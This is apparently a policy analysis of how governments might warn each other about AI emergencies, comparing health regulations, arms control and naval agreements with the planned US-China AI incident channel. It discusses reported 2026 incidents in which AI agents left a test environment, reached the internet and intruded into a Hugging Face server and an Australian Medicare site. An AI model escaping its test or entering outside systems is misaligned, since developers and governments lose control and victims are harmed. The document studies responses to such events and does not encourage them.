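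WHO learned of the first known cluster of Covid-19 cases, in Wuhan, from public reports on December 31, 2019. It asked China for information on January 1 and got a reply on January 3, although the International Health Regulations require an initial answer within 24 hours. WHO's emergency committee met but could not agree by January 23 on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and WHO declared one on January 30. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have made the declaration at least a week earlier. It also found that most countries did too little between the declaration and March, and called February 2020 a lost month.

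An earlier alarm would therefore have helped only if governments had acted on it. Part of the problem was that the regulations had only one level of alarm. Governments have since added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) describes. It took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which rejected the amendments.

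The regulations also do little to protect a country that reports promptly. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government would likewise have a reason to delay or withhold a report of an AI incident if it expected other countries to respond by blocking its AI companies' products.

### The Hugging Face breach as a health event

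The four questions apply to AI with few changes. "International spread" can mean an agent or its effects reaching another country, and "restrictions on travel or trade" can mean limits on foreign access to models or online services. The table applies the questions to the Hugging Face breach as of two dates.

| Question | OpenAI, June 27 | Hugging Face, July 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? | No: no known harm to outsiders | Yes: the intruder had controlled servers behind a widely used platform |
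| Unusual? | Yes: agents in a test were exchanging messages | Yes: an AI system had carried out the attack |
| International spread? | Unclear: agents had reached the internet in May, but the responders may not have known | Yes: nobody knew where the attacker was or what else it had entered |
| Restrictions? | No | Possibly: the US had cut off foreign users of two models in June over less |

By July 16, the answer to at least three of the questions was yes, so the US government would have had to notify other countries by July 17. It could have done so without knowing whose agents were responsible, which the public did not learn until July 21. Under the US agencies' definition of a control incident, however, officials would first have had to decide whether somebody had instructed the agents.

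In June the result depends on the answer to the third question. If the responders had connected the alarm with the internet access that colleagues had noticed in May, they would have had two yes answers almost two weeks before the breach.

The third question would filter out few incidents, because nearly every intrusion on the internet could spread abroad. A large but ordinary ransomware attack would be serious and could spread internationally, so governments would have to report it as an AI emergency if an agent took part. They could avoid much of this over-reporting by requiring that the event be unusual and that the answer to at least one other question be yes.

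### Keeping weapons from non-state groups

The early-warning agreements assume that an event has happened. For diffusion, the nearest precedents are the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540.

Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention commits members to consult each other about problems. Article VI allows a member to complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Article VII obliges members to help a country if the Council decides that a violation has put it in danger.

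Russia made the first complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention in October 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. In the UN Security Council, Russia and China voted for an investigation, three members voted against it, and ten abstained. Any permanent member accused in a complaint could veto an investigation. No country has ever invoked Article VII, and it is unclear whether the article covers a terrorist attack, because terrorist groups are not parties to the treaty and so can't violate it.

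The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russian President Yeltsin acknowledged the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later spent more than six years on an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose government and commercial secrets without catching cheaters. AI developers would probably raise the same objection to foreign inspectors in their data centers.

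Resolution 1540 is aimed directly at non-state groups. The UN Security Council adopted it in 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network was exposed for selling nuclear technology abroad. It requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by such groups to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology involved. Almost every country has reported to the Council's committee on the resolution at least once. But each government decides what counts as effective law, and the committee can't inspect or punish anyone.

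The resolution could already cover some AI models, because its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists. A country could add a model to its list if the model was unusually good at helping people make pathogens. The resolution does not cover cyber tools. A new resolution could extend the duty to every country at once, without years of ratification, but the United States and China would both have to let it pass.

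### Where the comparisons break down

Navies can order their own captains to keep their distance, but most of the AI agents in this year's incidents belonged to private companies. The nuclear convention shows that a government can promise to report a private company's accident. That promise works because governments license nuclear plants and inspectors visit them. Without a domestic law requiring developers to report quickly, an international promise on AI would cover only what companies chose to disclose.

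Arms control has depended on things that governments could count. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union checked missile limits with satellites, which could photograph silos and submarines. Satellite images can show a data center but not which model is running inside it, and a copy of the model's weights fits on a few disks. Agreements to warn the other side avoid this problem because neither side has to prove how much it has.

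But governments often have an extra reason to honor warning agreements, because other people may notice the accident anyway. Radiation from Chernobyl reached Swedish detectors, and sick travelers turn up in foreign hospitals. An AI agent may leave no trace that a victim recognizes. Australia apparently missed the intrusion into its Medicare site, so the US government could have kept quiet about it with little risk of being found out.

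A missile is an especially poor comparison for an AI agent that can copy itself, because a disarmed missile stays disarmed, while shutting down one copy of an agent can leave others running. An outbreak is a closer comparison, but the response would have to differ. Laboratories share samples of a new virus so that others can develop tests and vaccines, whereas sharing a dangerous model's weights would spread the capability. Governments would have to share descriptions, technical traces and patches instead.

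Most of the deadlines in the older agreements are also too long. A 24-hour deadline that began with the agents' first command on a Hugging Face production server would have expired at least 11 hours after they gained administrator-level access. Officials on duty would need permission to send a first warning without waiting for ministers to discuss it.

Finally, rivals fear giving away secrets. A report that an agent escaped a test may reveal how capable the model is and where the developer's defenses are weak. The older agreements limited this risk by requiring little disclosure. The nuclear convention doesn't require reactor designs, and the 1971 agreement doesn't require either side to explain how its warning systems work. During the Cold War, American scientists even shared information with the Soviet Union about technology that prevents unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because each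 side was safer if the other kept control of its own weapons.

### Missile, ship or pathogen?

These precedents support three different models for AI agreements.

| Model | What governments promise | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | To stay within agreed limits | Something both sides can count or inspect |
| Confidence-building | To warn and explain | Regular contact and answered calls |
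| Public health | To report early, share findings and protect people everywhere | Good monitoring at home and a body that others trust |

RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) argues for arms control, which it calls "SALT for the algorithm age" after the missile talks of the 1970s. It says the limits agreed in those talks did not require trust, only a shared belief that unlimited competition was more dangerous. This is a good answer to people who think rivals can never agree, but the problem of checking compliance remains. The article is mainly about autonomous targeting and military command systems, which governments own and could at least limit by order.

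Erica Lonergan favors the second model. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), she argues that the planned US-China dialogue and incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification. The naval agreement fits the description of a confidence-building measure well, except that it is legally binding.

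MacCarthy and Schonander also warn against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to lead to constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. They think even the analyst Paul Triolo expects too much. He accepts that the talks are not about arms control but hopes that the two governments will define red lines for cyberattacks, biosecurity and use by non-state groups.

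The argument for the public-health model is that AI risk is more like a pathogen than a missile. It can start by accident in a private laboratory and spread across borders without anyone's orders, and a country with poor defenses can put others in danger. Two nuclear powers can manage missiles between themselves, but a US-China channel would not have helped Australia in June.

Lonergan's argument and the pathogen argument can both be right, because one is about what two rivals will accept and the other is about how the danger spreads. When a stray agent might look like an attack, the two governments most urgently need to call each other, so the naval and nuclear agreements are the better guide. When anyone can copy a capability, a bilateral promise covers too few countries, so the health regulations are a better guide despite their poor record in 2020. Arms control is the hardest to apply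 to either problem, though it may become more practical if someone finds a way to verify what a data center is running without seeing the model.

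## What have the United States and China agreed on AI emergencies?

In September 2026, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up an incident channel for warning each other. By late November, neither government appeared to have said publicly what would trigger a warning, who would receive it or what the recipient should do next.

The table compares the two governments' accounts of each step so far.

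| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Complaint about US restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on a protocol to keep models from non-state groups | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting again by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again in November, and an incident channel |
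| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions (Bessent, in an interview) | More communication on AI safety, and AI always under human control |

### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Each delegation spent part of the day complaining about the other country. The two governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

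The two presidents made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the promise, though it required little of them, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision and neither can check whether the other keeps the promise.

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments described different results. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI in general, while Bessent announced the planned protocol on non-state groups. He expected talks on it to begin within four to eight weeks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that sources told Reuters in July that the two countries would meet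 in September, and that Paul Triolo expected them to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model".

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York about 18 weeks after the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. That description is accurate because the Geneva talks were separate from the mechanism. Sing Tao Daily reported that the two sides wanted a formal dialogue and an emergency line.

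Trump and Xi confirmed both plans in Washington a few days later. Neither government appears to have published a separate protocol on non-state groups, although such a protocol was the main American announcement in May.

### How the two accounts differ

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The official Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to artificial intelligence. The difference in terms matters little if both governments mean the same technology.

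It matters whether the two countries mean the same thing by "incident". In October the US agencies defined a control incident to exclude actions an attacker told the agent to take. China has announced a channel for "AI-related incidents", which could easily include a ransomware attack that uses an AI model. If a gang used an American model to attack Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials might expect a call that US officials did not think they had to make.

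Lonergan quotes another part of the Chinese account, according to which the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and AI must stay under human control. These aims cover both emergencies that worry governments, but they do not commit either government to tell the other when prevention has failed.

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident might mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. The public statements do not answer either question, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the statements do not explain what happens after an alert. The two governments may have settled some of this privately, which would be enough for the officials who use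 the channel, but a developer or a foreign victim would not know how to reach them.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American plans for the next talks on November 10. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was working yet.

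Trump and Xi met on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump said afterwards that minimal safeguards would be good. When a journalist asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI safety risks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

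The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". A ship's automatic gun that shot down an incoming missile on its own would break the first version of the agreement but not the second.

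VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the meeting contains this agreement. The agreement is therefore weaker than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

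The agreement would also do little in the emergencies described here. An agent that escaped from a company's test would not be conducting a military operation, because no military would have launched it. The agreement could still make an automated system less likely to respond with force to an intrusion by such an agent before a person had reviewed it.

Officials were to hold their own exchange after the summit. Taiwan's United Daily News reported on November 21 that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27 and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place, or that it settled anything about thresholds, staffing or duties after an alert.

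Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government seems to have published plans to discuss AI there, and a dispute over chips may take up much of the meeting. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Some of the discussion is also returning to prevention. In an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. This is worth discussing and overlaps with Bessent's interest in testing. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so rules that apply only to releases would not have covered them.

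### A more detailed design

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, have proposed much more detailed arrangements. Godek and Elmgren designed a permanent dialogue with four functions, and Elmgren and Koh had earlier published provisional recommendations for the warning channel. The table combines the two proposals.

| | Announced by the governments | Proposed by the IAPS researchers |
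|---|---|---|
| Definitions | None | Shared definitions and categories of risks and incidents |
| Routine exchange | Views on risks and benefits; methods of testing models | Information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules |
| Warnings | A channel for serious incidents | Agreed notification procedures, with three tiers of use |
| After an incident | Nothing | Consultation and a review |
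| People | Bessent and He lead the dialogue; nobody named for the channel | A coordinating group and specialist subgroups |

The subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian bodies. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defense channels to cover military AI in the physical world. The two militaries would then handle a drone that strayed towards a foreign ship, while the cybersecurity specialists would handle an agent in a bank's network. The whole structure would be introduced in phases.

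Elmgren and Koh explain why the two countries' existing hotlines are unsuitable. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead taken data from a Chinese company early on July 11, a call requested immediately would have gone through early on July 13, the day Hugging Face locked them out. The people on these hotlines also lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is. They may not answer in a crisis, as American callers found after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

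The researchers propose keeping the new channel voluntary and limiting it to facts about incidents. Officials would use it regularly for non-emergency messages so that it still works in an emergency. They would not use it to argue over attribution, and they would handle a state's clearly hostile acts through other channels. Limiting that last exclusion to clearly hostile acts should leave officials free to call while the cause of an incident is still unknown.

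The weakest part of the proposal is its definition of an AI incident, which requires a danger to life or property that calls for "an urgent large-scale response". The intrusion into Australia's Medicare site would not have met this standard, and the Hugging Face breach probably would not have either. An agent that entered a Chinese ministry's website and took nothing might not qualify, although the intrusion could easily cause a diplomatic crisis if Chinese officials mistook it for espionage. The routine exchanges could cover such cases, but only if officials held them often enough. An intrusion into the other country's systems should probably justify a call even if it does no damage.

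### Authority in one place, expertise in another

An example illustrates Xiao's "expertise-authority gap". Suppose an engineer at an American developer notices that one of the company's AI agents is inside a Chinese port's computer system. She knows what the agent is doing and how to stop it, but she can't speak for the US government, and Chinese officials have little reason to believe her. A senior American official could assure them that it is not an attack, but would first need someone to explain the problem. In Beijing, an official with the power to delay retaliation would need a specialist to judge whether the American explanation was plausible.

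The warning has to pass from the engineer to an American official, then to a Chinese official, and then to a Chinese specialist. Each step takes time and may distort the message. If the American official says the agent "escaped", for instance, the Chinese official might reasonably think nobody can turn it off, when the engineer meant only that it had left its test environment.

Elmgren and Koh propose closing the gap by pairing a diplomatic body with a technical one in each country. In the United States, the State Department, which has experience running the American end of the nuclear notification system, could work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests leading companies' models before release. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, which has both technical knowledge and close access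 to senior leaders.

The Cyberspace Administration is China's internet censor and operates as both a state agency and a Communist Party body. The researchers suggest using only its state identity, but this is unlikely to reassure an American developer asked to send it technical details. Americans would accept the foreign ministry more easily, but its staff would take longer to understand the message.

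Under the current arrangement, Bessent and He can both reach their presidents quickly, but neither the US Treasury nor the vice premier's trade team evaluates AI models. They could bring in people who do, and perhaps they already have.

Keeping AI within the trade talks also has advantages. The September meeting was the eighth round under this mechanism, so the two teams know each other and meet fairly often. But the same people are bargaining over tariffs and rare minerals, and the trade truce runs out in January. If those talks collapse, China could suspend the AI dialogue, as it has suspended military contacts. Elmgren and Koh also note that China has demanded concessions for taking part in bilateral mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same dangers, so that neither sees the channel as a favor to the other.

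### Do the two governments want the same thing?

Optimists about the talks usually start with the threat from non-state groups. Neither government gains if a criminal gang can shut down a bank or a terrorist can make a pathogen, and each would like to know if the other discovers a plan to do either.

Most leading American models are closed, while almost all of China's are open-weight. A promise to keep powerful models from non-state groups could therefore require China to change how its companies release models, but leave American companies' practices largely unchanged. In his CNBC interview, Bessent described some Chinese models as "dangerous" because attackers use them, and said that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chinese officials might well conclude that the protocol was aimed more at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek than at terrorists.

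The two governments are more likely to agree on measures that place a similar burden on both, such as warning each other of an attack in progress or sharing technical traces of a criminal group's AI agents. Kyle Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. But Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty on AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

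In Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had some bad elements that people needed to watch, but he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire wants real constraints on Chinese AI, but China seems to have little reason to accept them from a president who refuses similar limits at home.

Chinese state media and commentators have suggested that the United States asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected more controls on Chinese AI. That prediction came true on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But this isn't good evidence that the talks are a tool of containment, because the Commerce Department could restrict chips without them. Negotiations over who may have which models could be such a tool, but an emergency telephone line could hardly slow China's AI industry.

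Other Chinese experts are more hopeful. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) welcomed the May summit for moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" and described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising.

### What a warning gives away

The two countries also face unequal risks of revealing weaknesses through a warning. American developers have disclosed many cases of unauthorized agent behavior this year, while comparable disclosures from Chinese developers are hard to find. If both governments promised to report such cases, the United States would probably send most of the early warnings. Some members of Congress would object that this helps Chinese intelligence.

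Telling China about an incident would give away little if the companies were going to disclose it anyway, since China would only learn of it sooner. The first message also needn't name the model or explain how it got out.

Keeping quiet also carries a risk, because Chinese investigators who found the agent themselves would have the technical traces without the American explanation. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government could assure the other in such a case that it was not under deliberate attack. China would be more likely to believe an American explanation if it came before any accusation.

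A voluntary channel lets each government decide case by case whether to warn the other. This makes the channel easier to accept but least reliable for the most embarrassing incidents. If China never sends a warning, American officials won't know whether Chinese agents are better controlled, Chinese developers have missed incidents, or the government has chosen not to disclose them.

### Who is missing?

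AI companies are the most obvious absence from the channel. They hold the transcripts and can usually stop the agent, but neither government has announced a role for them. Jensen Huang attended the Beijing and Washington summits while he was head of Nvidia, but his company sold chips and he could not have switched off a model. The IAPS design includes industry representatives, but companies also need to know which officials to call and whether they can be punished for what they report.

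The US-China agreement also does not cover America's allies. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion twelve weeks after it happened, and nothing in the agreement would make the next such notice faster. If the channel works, China could learn about an American agent in its networks sooner than Australia learns about one in Australian networks. The US government could avoid this by promising its allies at least as much warning as it gives China, but it has not publicly done so.

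The agreement also leaves out countries that host models developed elsewhere. The new US chip rules were partly a response to Chinese organizations renting computing power in overseas data centers. If a Chinese model went out of control in a Malaysian data center, neither the US nor the Chinese government could lawfully turn off the machines. The Malaysian authorities could, but they would not be on the call. Open-weight models make this problem much larger because any country with enough computers can host them, and the developer may not know they are running there.

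Russia came closer to the discussion in November, when President Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Putin said afterwards that the three broadly agreed on the need to pay attention to some security risks of AI. Russia has not announced that it will join the channel. Including Russia would be awkward, since Russian-speaking criminals are among the people the United States and China might want to discuss.

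### What other international bodies can do

The network of AI safety institutes could provide expertise that diplomats lack. It began in November 2024 with the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. Its members compare ways of testing models and sometimes run tests together. During an emergency, a Japanese official unfamiliar with the model involved could ask a British colleague who had tested it.

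However, China isn't a member of the network, and the institutes weren't set up to respond to emergencies. Most can't order a company to do anything. Their tests also take days or weeks, so the network would be more useful for explaining what a model can do than for finding a particular agent.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, but it would be of little use during an attack. The G7's older network for computer crime is more practical. Since 1997, police forces have used it to contact each other at any hour and ask each other to preserve electronic evidence, and dozens of countries outside the G7 have joined. If an agent used a rented server in another member country, investigators could ask the police there to have the logs saved before the hosting company deleted them, though the network doesn't give investigators the power to shut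 the server down.

The UN Security Council can meet within hours, but the United States and China can each veto any action. The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These may help countries agree on the risks over several years, but they could not help stop an uncontrolled agent during an emergency.

The most useful UN resource in the first hours of an emergency may be its directory of contact points for computer security, which opened in May 2024 and has been joined by more than 100 countries. Each government can name a diplomat and a technical specialist for other governments to call during a serious cyber incident. A country in the directory could use it to ask about an unknown agent in its networks without waiting for the United States and China to invite it into their channel. But answering is voluntary, and the specialist may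 never have dealt with an AI agent.
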